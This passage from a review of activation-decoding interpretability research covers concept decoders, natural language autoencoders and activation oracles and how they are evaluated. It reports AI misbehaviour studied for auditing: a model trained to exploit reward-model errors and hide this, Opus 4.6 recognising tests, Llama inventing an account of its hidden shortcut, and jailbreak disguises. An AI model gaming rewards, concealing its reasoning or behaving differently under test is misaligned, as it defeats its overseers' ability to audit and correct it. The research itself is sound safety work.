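They also used Transluce's SynthSys data about users to test whether the dictionary covers a wide enough range of concepts. For an attribute such as marital status, they looked for the single concept whose strength best separates two values, such as married and divorced, and measured its accuracy on new examples.

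Both measures improved with more pretraining up to 72 million tokens and began to level off past 100 million. Without the extra loss, the description scores levelled off by 72 million tokens, and coverage got worse between 36 and 72 million. Huang and colleagues used the version trained on 72 million tokens for everything that follows, and generated descriptions for its whole dictionary.

The researchers trained SAEs on the same text for comparison. Below 36 million tokens, the concept decoder had a better dictionary than SAEs with either 16 or 50 active concepts. With more data, SAEs with 50 active concepts overtook it. Allowing more active concepts helped the SAEs considerably but, in preliminary trials, did not help the concept decoder. It is less clear how the two compare with 16 active concepts each, because the researchers claim an advantage over SAEs at high sparsity in the paper's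 introduction but describe the scaling of the two as comparable in a caption.

To find the cause of the plateau, Huang and colleagues built hybrids that reconstruct the activation, as an SAE does. The hybrids were trained to minimise the change in Llama's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation, whereas an SAE is trained to match the original number by number. The hybrids levelled off in the same way, and their coverage fell as the data increased. So the plateau seems to come from training on predictions, not from having a learned decoder.

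They suggest that prediction may be too easy a task. A few concepts are enough to predict the next words about as well as the encoder ever will, and after that the errors provide little signal for learning more. Reconstruction must account for all 4,096 numbers in the activation, which leaves more to learn.

Steinhardt calls the approach scalable by design, and there is an obvious way to add more data and compute, but the dictionary stops improving at around 100 million tokens. That is very early, considering that language models train on trillions. Huang and colleagues say that going further may require a richer training objective or a better architecture.

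### Questions about users

After pretraining, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on questions from SynthSys about what Llama assumes about its user. They froze the encoder, which kept the concepts the same and their descriptions valid. Half the training examples were still web text, to stop the decoder from forgetting what it had learned. They trained on 78 of the 80 user attributes and tested on the other two, gender and age, with multiple-choice questions.

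The main comparison was with a LatentQA decoder, which has no encoder and receives all 4,096 numbers at each position. The concept decoder did badly after a little pretraining but about as well as LatentQA from 36 million tokens onward, which is a good result given how much the bottleneck discards. Huang and colleagues used LatentQA's architecture but trained it on SynthSys, with or without web text first, instead of on Pan and colleagues' much broader set of questions about goals and personas.

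They also replaced the encoder with their best SAE, kept it frozen throughout, and trained the decoder in both stages as before, but accuracy was poor. So an SAE that scores well on descriptions can still be a poor input for a decoder, and training the encoder and decoder together seems to matter.

Conversely, a decoder can learn to use concepts that a person might misread. In one of the paper's examples, the system message says the user is a woman, and the user asks about brain fog. The relevant concepts include words for girls and female pronouns. In another, the system message implies that the user is a man, and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts are the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder can learn that these names indicate a man, but a person reading the list might easily conclude that the model was thinking about someone called Jeff.

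Huang and colleagues are aware of this. The encoder learns concepts that help a language model, which they call a "(very rough) proxy for the human". Steinhardt suggests rewarding the system for how well people perform using its output, perhaps with another language model in their place. In his view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, so a bottleneck could consist of logical formulas instead of a list. Such formulas can express how concepts relate to one another. Mu and Andreas used them to describe neurons in 2020, but some of their formulas were also hard to read.

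### Disguised requests, secret hints and injected concepts

Huang and colleagues then tested the decoder on three problems unlike its training questions. On each, they compared it with LatentQA and with asking Llama directly. They also loosened the bottleneck from 16 concepts per token to 32 or 64, or removed it and gave the decoder the raw activations. They had trained the decoder only with 16 concepts per token, so the other settings gave it unfamiliar input.

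For the first problem, they took 50 harmful requests that Llama normally refuses and disguised each in three known ways, which they call 3 Words, Distractors and Dream. They dropped the few cases where Llama had not complied after ten attempts. The decoder received activations from the request but not from the reply, and had to describe what the assistant was thinking about. They counted an answer as aware if it explicitly named the harmful activity.

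On Dream, the decoder with 16 concepts scored 50% on awareness, and every other method scored below 30%. On 3 Words, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score. Averaged over the disguises, concept decoders did better than both LatentQA and asking Llama, though the results varied a lot. More pretraining helped, most visibly on 3 Words, where awareness appeared only at around 72 million tokens. Allowing 32 concepts also helped, but allowing 64 sometimes made results worse.

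All the methods were sensitive to how the question was worded, so Huang and colleagues tried three wordings and reported the best result for each method and disguise. This is fair to the competing methods, but an auditor would not know in advance which wording to trust.

The request also contains the harmful activity in some form, so a decoder could score well by reconstructing that part of the text. This would still be useful for monitoring, but it wouldn't show that Llama had recognised the request as harmful. If finding the activity in the text is enough, a more capable model that reads the request might do just as well. GPT-5-mini, which graded the answers, was an obvious candidate, but the comparison includes only Llama's own reports.

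The second problem was to reveal a secret hint. The user asks for a prime number that Llama can't work out, such as the 9,950th, and the message includes the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" that Llama may use but must not mention. Llama gives the right answer, but when asked afterwards whether it used a shortcut, it tends to make one up, such as "a dash of computational magic".

Both kinds of decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. The concept decoder without its bottleneck did best, with LatentQA close behind. With 16 concepts, the concept decoder had no real success until it had trained on 72 million tokens.

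Llama's denials are less surprising than they sound, because the user's message told it to pretend that it had figured out the answer. Text inversion may also explain much of the decoders' success. One of the concept decoder's answers mentions a recommendation to pretend that the assistant figured it out, which comes straight from the user's message. Huang and colleagues give no results for the same questions without a hint, so it is unclear how often a decoder would report a shortcut that did not exist.

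The third problem avoids much of this difficulty because the answer appears nowhere in the text. It adapts an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who added vectors for concepts to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 20% of the time. For each of Lindsey's 58 concepts, Huang and colleagues generated two short passages, one that hints at the concept and one on something unrelated. They took the difference between the two sets of activations, multiplied it by three, and added it to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." They then asked the decoder to name any concept the assistant was thinking about.

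The concept decoder named the injected concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama, although it had never been trained on altered activations. With 16 concepts, it improved with pretraining until it did as well as the version without the bottleneck. Its answers ranged from correct (the Fibonacci sequence) to close (astronomy, for "satellites") to wrong (a virtual assistant, for "dog"). A decoder that only reconstructed the text would have returned "Hi." These results are the paper's best evidence that the decoder responds to the activations themselves, although a strong vector added on purpose is probably easier to detect than a concept that arises in the model without intervention.

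A lightly modified copy of Llama can name a concept that Llama can't. Barez and colleagues think this kind of fine-tuning brings out and refines an ability the model already has. As evidence, they cite the partial success that models have at Lindsey's task without being trained for it.

SAEs still have an advantage in this test when a person reads the dictionary directly. Huang and colleagues took the 16 concepts closest to each injected vector and checked whether their descriptions were relevant. The lists from both dictionaries reliably included at least one related concept, but the SAE's list usually had more. The concept decoder's best matches for "bags" included "purse" and "handbag", but one of its matches for "dog" was about a plural marker. Huang and colleagues conclude that a standard SAE may still be the best dictionary for studying a model's activations.

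### What the bottleneck costs

On the questions about users, removing the bottleneck improved accuracy after 18 million tokens of pretraining but reduced it after 36 million and 72 million. So with enough training, the encoder had learned to pass on the information needed to answer them. The pattern was similar for the injected concepts. But on the secret hints and on 3 Words, even the fully trained decoder did better with raw activations, perhaps because the important information is spread over more concepts than the encoder lets through.

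The decoder that best reveals hints has no list of concepts, so its answers are as hard to trace as an oracle's. This is a problem for the method because traceable answers are its main advantage.

Even without its bottleneck, the concept decoder beat LatentQA on all three problems, on average. With the bottleneck removed, the two have the same architecture, and both were trained on the same web text and user questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that training through a bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to finer distinctions. That would be a benefit even if people never used the concepts. However, they report no repeat runs, and two training runs of the same design could differ a lot.

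### Checking an answer against the concepts

An auditor who gets a surprising claim from an oracle can ask again or run a separate experiment. A concept decoder also lets the auditor see which concepts were active and read their descriptions.

Huang and colleagues tried this on refusals. They gave Llama 50 undisguised harmful requests, which it refused, typically citing the user's safety. They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. About half the time, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason for refusing.

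The list of concepts offers some support for the decoder's answers. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that begins "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts" and later mentions circumstances of responsibility. The describer wrote this from unrelated web passages and had no access to the refusals or the decoder's answers, so it could not have copied the idea of liability from them. If the decoder had made up its answer, there would be no particular reason to expect a matching concept near the top of the list.

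The agreement is weaker than 48 out of 50 suggests. According to its description, the concept is also active on full stops, and the example request in the paper ends with one, so the concept might be just as active on a polite request for a recipe. Running the encoder on 50 harmless requests would settle this, but Huang and colleagues report no such comparison. The concept was active in nearly every case, but the decoder mentioned liability in only half, so the concept's activity doesn't explain why the decoder mentioned liability in some cases and not others.

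Even if the concept does represent legal matters, it could be active because the requests describe crimes, whether or not legal concerns made Llama refuse. An activation can also encode something that later layers never use. Huang and colleagues accept that they can't easily distinguish a model that cares about safety from one concerned about legal consequences, and they claim only that legal concerns are present in Llama's representations. Suppressing the concept and checking whether Llama still refuses would at least test whether the concept has any influence. Removing the concept from the decoder's input and repeating the question would show whether the decoder's answer depended on it.

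In another case, experiments of this kind already existed. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. 9.11 comes after 9.9 if both are read as dates. Transluce had found in 2024 that neurons related to dates contribute to this error and that suppressing them corrects it. The decoder's answers and the list of concepts are consistent with that result, but only the intervention establishes a cause.

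## Natural language autoencoders: training on reconstruction

A decoder trained on correct answers can learn only from activations whose contents are already known. Pan and colleagues used instructions to establish those contents, and Karvonen and colleagues mainly used the text around the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that needs no questions or labels. One model describes an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

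The pair is called a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a bottleneck. The bottleneck is a short list of features in an SAE and a few paragraphs of English in an NLA.

The three lead authors, Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong, had also co-written the activation oracle paper. They wanted a tool for the early stage of an audit, when researchers have a strange transcript but only a vague idea of what went wrong, and so don't yet know what to ask an oracle.

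### The decoder and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The decoder, which the paper calls an activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in that prompt.

The reconstructor is a copy that stops at layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear conversion turns its vector at the last token into an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation $h$. It never receives the original text. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two, after scaling activations to length 1:

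$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

### Starting from written summaries

Unmodified copies of the subject model are a poor starting point for the autoencoder's two models. The decoder writes nonsense at first because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of an embedding. In some early runs, the text stayed garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary fine-tuning. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that stops at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name "Joseon" needed completing and that an account of a cabinet meeting was about to begin. The decoder learns to write Claude's summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor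 learns to produce that activation from the summary.

So an NLA does use labels at first, but they are guesses, because Claude sees only the passage and has to guess how another model might interpret it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases.

### Getting a training signal through text

In an ordinary autoencoder, calculus shows how a small change to the code in the middle would change the error. This doesn't work with words, because the decoder has to choose one token or another, and there is nothing slightly closer to "billion" than "million". The reconstructor avoids the problem, since its input is finished text and its target is a known vector. The decoder needs reinforcement learning, which means trying several descriptions and making the better ones more likely. Each training step on the open models goes as follows:

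1. The decoder writes a group of descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one.
3. An ordinary regression step moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the true activation.
4. A reinforcement learning step makes the descriptions with below-average error more likely and the others less likely.

With invented numbers, a group for the activation at "175" in the sentence about GPT-3 might look like this:

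| Description | Squared error | Compared with the average of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a language model, with "billion" expected next | 0.08 | 0.22 better |
| A technical text that has just given a number | 0.20 | 0.10 better |
| A report on a company's sales | 0.40 | 0.10 worse |
| A recipe | 0.52 | 0.22 worse |

Nobody checks the meaning of the descriptions. If the description about a recipe had given the smallest reconstruction error, training would have made the decoder more likely to write about recipes.

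Nothing so far requires readable text either, and two large language models could in principle settle on a private code. Besides starting from fluent summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this with a penalty for drifting away from them. The decoder maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \lVert h - \hat h \rVert\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

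The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the decoder as its word probabilities, $\pi$, move away from those it had after training on the summaries, $\pi_{\text{start}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

The researchers looked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The writing did get steadily worse during training.

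### Measuring the reconstruction

The paper reports reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Suppose two activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), and guessing that both times gives a mean squared error of 1. If the reconstructor instead returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (−0.96, 0.28) for the second, the squared errors are 0.40 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76.

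After training on the summaries, an NLA typically has an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The descriptions also became more informative during training. Scores improved for all three models on five tests of whether the descriptions contained facts known from the text, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Opus 4.6. As the researchers point out, a language model with access to the text would do well on all five tests, so they can be used to compare NLAs but not to show that NLAs are needed.

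### Editing a description to change the model

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, it can also be used to test whether the content of a description affects what the subject model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The decoder's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and "rabbit" is the rhyme Opus usually goes on to write. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation. When the added difference was scaled up enough, Opus stopped writing "rabbit" and ended on "mouse" or "house" instead, though the edit worked only about half the time.

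An edit containing the word "mouse" might just make "mouse" more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus nearly always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description increased the frequency of odd answers more than a random change to the activation did. However, the researchers found the original behavior brittle and apparently couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

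The most useful case involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the reply began, and almost never to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the method because the faulty data exists whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

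### Audits of Claude models

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognises tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. They flagged a transcript if any description indicated awareness of a test. According to Anthropic, this happened on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. On seven of the 16 evaluations, the rate exceeded 5% even though Opus never mentioned a test.

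The flags became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model away from awareness of a test, and more common when they steered it toward that awareness. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that an activation encoding "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way. The results suggest that Opus represents some difference between tests and real use, but not that it has concluded it is being tested. The method also misses cases. In a blackmail scenario, Opus openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

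The other main test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a study at Oxford, which described supposed errors in the system that scored the model's answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They had also trained the model to exploit these errors and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the model had learned these were documented errors. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

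The decoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights had also been trained on the invented documents. Given an activation about chocolate, it could have produced the study from its own weights. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way, but the result doesn't establish that the activation encoded the study.

The choice of layer also mattered. The winning NLA read from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for such errors. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned individual biases but never the scoring system. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

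Existing NLAs transfer to some extent to new versions of a model, which helps because training a new one for every version would be expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied decoders for four open models, unchanged, to versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word, and their output included the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

### Working without a question

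Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle whether Opus thought its English-speaking user was Russian. They also argue that a "yes" would have been weaker evidence than an unprompted mention, because an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question.

In return, users lose control over what the NLA describes. Its few hundred words may all be about a passage's style and leave out the property an auditor is looking for, so an omission is weak evidence that the property is absent.

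The researchers tried to make NLA decoders answer questions about activations by fine-tuning them on Pan and colleagues' data. The resulting oracles did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and a decoder first trained to reproduce the preceding text was often as good and took less compute to train.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 580 chip-hours. The activation oracle for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, took 90 chip-hours to train on H200s. Each NLA description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a transcript is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

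### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims. For Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were accurate 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%, according to figures quoted in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study from the research training programme MATS. The false claims are usually related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the decoder named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

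The share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though a false detail should make reconstruction less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how claims affect reconstruction by deleting them one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. The researchers recommend reading for themes, trusting claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

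Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy directly by having another model check the descriptions against the text and adding its score to the reward. Using this score for the last fifty steps of training made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the decoder instead learned to write vague descriptions, such as "likely university setting" for a university's Korean-language event. Neither method checks claims about the subject model's reasoning.

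### An independent attempt on Qwen3-8B

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Slava Chalnev with independently developing almost the same method, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. Chalnev used the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and first trained the decoder on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and text prediction, rather than on Claude's summaries. In the next 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the decoder wrote four descriptions per activation and was rewarded for the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt vectors. This similarity reached about 0.8.

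The descriptions usually kept the structure of a passage but changed the particulars. In a word problem where Alice gives away apples, the decoder wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. On six yes/no tasks, a language model that answered from the description always did worse than a linear probe on the same activation:

| Property | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
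| About sports | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The failure on language came partly from training only on English, and a version trained on multilingual data scored 78.5%. The arithmetic results are more worrying. After prompts such as "4 * 7 = ", the decoder never gave a correct two-digit answer, although a probe could recover the first digit every time. The information was in the activation, but training on reconstruction had not taught the decoder to report it.

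The descriptions were nevertheless distinctive. Among 1,000 activations, the vector rebuilt from a description was closest to the right one 95.7% of the time.

### What a good reconstruction proves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even related to the activation's meaning. They argue for trusting NLAs based on outside checks, such as the case of the faulty training data. They suggest the method works because the descriptions start out readable and their length is limited. A description can't quote a long passage in full, so describing the model's processing may be a more efficient use of the space.

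However, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A description that only quotes the end of the passage can therefore reach an FVE in the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, even though it doesn't describe what the model is doing.

The MATS researchers showed that an NLA needs little factual accuracy to score well on FVE. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one from the usual summaries and one from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first reached an FVE of 0.70, with 7.6% of its claims about the text true, and the second reached 0.68, with 0.7% true. The scores were probably this close partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and that part matters most for reconstruction. Before reinforcement learning, 21% of the first NLA's claims had been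 true, so its accuracy fell as its reconstruction improved. Both NLAs were far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

Training removes text that doesn't help reconstruction. When the MATS researchers ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the phrase disappeared within 100 steps. But training doesn't penalize a false statement that helps reconstruct the activation.

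Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly, using a published NLA's reconstructor to judge between descriptions. An activation's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version of itself with one false claim inserted only 60.2% of the time. With a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. The test treats the decoder's own descriptions as true, but some of them presumably contained errors already.

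Šekrst and Geld make the general argument with a two-part description of an activation. The first part identifies the activation as one that occurs around words like "sorry", and the second explains it as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the vector, the second part, which an auditor mostly wants to know about, can be false without making the reconstruction worse.

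The descriptions can still be useful. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what a writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with an NLA's descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. But the reconstruction score, which training maximises, doesn't reliably show when in training a decoder is most useful. Over 500 steps, the descriptions became better at revealing secret words. After about the first 100, they became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used to answer mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving.

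## Testing whether answers come from the activations

Many of the decoders' correct answers could come from text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the input text and answers from that. If a decoder does nothing more, the user could get similar answers more easily by asking a language model about the input text, which they already have.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests how much of the decoders' success could come from text inversion and from their own knowledge. Privileged information here means information available from inspecting a model's internals but not from reading its input or prompting it.

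### Answering the same questions without activations

The first experiment reuses the six factual tasks on which Pan and colleagues compared LatentQA with Patchscopes. The researchers trained a LatentQA decoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of Llama with the input text but no activations.

In a second experiment, they trained another copy of Llama on web passages to reproduce a passage from its layer 15 activations. With the activations of every token, the copies were nearly word-perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. These are the shares of correct answers:

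| Fact requested | LatentQA | Llama with the input text | Llama with the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | .79 | .82 | .82 |
| Country a food comes from | .45 | .58 | .59 |
| Position an athlete plays | .66 | .59 | .58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | .84 | .76 | .76 |
| Company behind a product | .67 | .67 | .68 |
| Constellation of a star | .41 | .43 | .42 |
| Average | .64 | .64 | .64 |

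LatentQA does better on the two questions about athletes, but an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and an ordinary chat model often takes longer than that to answer. With Mistral's Ministral-8B, using the input text alone gave an average of .68, compared with .61 for LatentQA.

Text inversion is much harder from a single activation. The best reconstructions scored 13 on BLEU and kept the sentence structure but got the names wrong, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Decoders that receive one activation are therefore less open to this objection than decoders that receive fifty.

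These experiments show that the six tasks can't distinguish a decoder that interprets activations from one that reconstructs text, but they don't show that LatentQA's decoder reconstructs text. An ordinary Llama that reads the input computes the same activations along the way, so even a perfect decoder could hardly beat it on these questions. The comparison with it is therefore limited evidence against LatentQA's decoder.

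### Facts about invented people

A better test uses facts that the subject model has learned but that neither the input nor the decoder contains. The same researchers built PersonaQA for this purpose. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and generated 500 biographies and interviews about each person. They fine-tuned the subject model on these texts but not the decoder. The subject model then processed only "My name is" and one person's name, and the decoder had to answer questions about that person.

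PersonaQA has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, PersonaQA-Shuffled, the researchers reassigned the same facts at random, so he might come from France and like skiing. In the third, PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the people and the facts are made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

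| Version | Llama with only the name | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scores are averages over the six kinds of fact. LatentQA did best when the facts matched what anyone might guess from the name, and scored close to zero when they did not. Patchscopes appears to do better on the shuffled version, but it gets 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer that can receive the activation. An ordinary Llama with 32 attempts and no activations scored 19% on favorite sports, close to the 24% for Patchscopes.

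The researchers also scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled model against the original facts, which that model had never learned. For countries, 94% of the answers matched the original facts and 3% matched the shuffled ones, so the decoder was evidently guessing from the name. Yet it gave the original country only 72% of the time for the model that had learned the original facts. The activations didn't convey the facts, but they must have affected the decoder's answers somehow, unless the two tests differed in some other way.

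Next, the researchers fine-tuned a decoder on some of the fantasy people too, using a larger set of 200 people and at most ten possible answers per question. Its average on people left out of its training rose from zero to 24%. But the decoder averaged 27% in a control where the subject model had not been trained on any of these people. The activations in the control could not have contained the facts, so the decoder was presumably drawing on answers it had learned in its own training.

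### The oracle builders' reply

Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on activation oracles. The original data was not public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version, covering 100 people. They fine-tuned four models on it and gave the resulting activations to oracles trained only on the models before fine-tuning.

For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to about 14% with an oracle trained on the full mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%, although the broader mixture made no clear difference for that model. Many answers were shared by only three to five of the 100 people, so a single guess would usually be right less than 14% of the time. The oracles therefore seem to recover some facts that exist only in the subject model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues compare the oracles only with other decoders. A cleaner control would give the oracle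 the original model's activations for the same names, since any correct answers would then have to be guesses.

The 14% is hard to judge because nobody knows how much of the information is in the activations. The researchers couldn't train a probe to find out, because there were too few people per answer. They could train one on the 200 fantasy people, where it averaged 25%, but the activations may contain more information than that suggests, since the probe had only about 16 examples of each answer to learn from.

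The subject models' recall of the facts was also unreliable. They answered more than 80% of questions like "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. A model may retrieve a favorite sport only when a question calls for it, and the text "My name is Maria Silva" does not. In that case the fact would not be in the activations, and failing to report it would not be a decoder error. A score of zero on PersonaQA could therefore mean either a bad decoder or an activation that did not contain the fact, which weakens both the original negative results and the explanation for the oracles' low scores.

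Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, though ideally a decoder would indicate when it has found nothing.

### Oracles on safety problems

In March 2026, three researchers published tests of the released oracles on tasks closer to real safety work. The subject model was mostly Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers wanted to know what an oracle could add to that written reasoning, and they compared the oracles with simpler methods where they could.

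| Task | Oracle | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that an answer was biased toward the user's view | 0.60 AUC | 0.77 AUC (probe) |
| Predict which of two answers is coming | 0.55 AUC | 0.50 AUC (guessing) |
| Choose the reason for a change of approach from four options | 66% correct | 47% correct (language model given the same few tokens) |
| Reproduce the preceding tokens | 45% overlap | 20% overlap (same) |
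| Reproduce the following tokens | 38% overlap | 30% overlap (same) |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The oracle leads most clearly at reproducing nearby text, the task that makes up most of its training. Its lead on the multiple-choice task is three questions out of 15. The comparison on bias is unfair to the oracle because the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples.

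Open-ended answers were worse. A language model judged 77 of them and rated about half as vague or generic. For example, an oracle might say that the model is working through cases, which is uninformative because it is true of most logic puzzles. Specific answers were often invented. During a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle mentioned the letters of BANANA. When asked to predict the result of a calculation, it kept answering 10 and 12, even when the correct result was 138 or −8369.

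The most informative trial controlled for the text. The researchers gave Qwen complete and incomplete versions of problems, such as a swimming pool problem that gave either the length and width or only the area. They then found phrases that occurred naturally in the reasoning for both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations from those phrases, so the tokens were identical but the problem was different. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

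The researchers also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, at about 2,300 points where it did so. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after excluding those that a language model could work out from the preceding text. In 15 further cases, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen backtracked for a different reason. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tokens whose activations it had received.

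The decoder's own knowledge made an experiment on censorship hard to interpret. Qwen has information about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings but avoids discussing them. The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from harmless ones every time, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation usually did about as well. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training seems to have made Qwen less likely to refuse, so a user who asked what the model was withholding might get an answer from the oracle's own knowledge instead of the activations.

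One positive result is harder to attribute to the text alone. The researchers pushed Qwen's activations slightly toward pirate speech. A language model that read Qwen's text found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. The test covered only one concept, which is an easy one for a decoder whose training data includes many personas.

### Four repairs to the training

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues, with Karvonen as a mentor and co-author, tried to fix the vague and invented answers. They suspected that the LatentQA conversations were partly to blame, because many of the questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain. A decoder can answer such questions correctly only by recovering the prompt's text or guessing, so training on them would reward invention.

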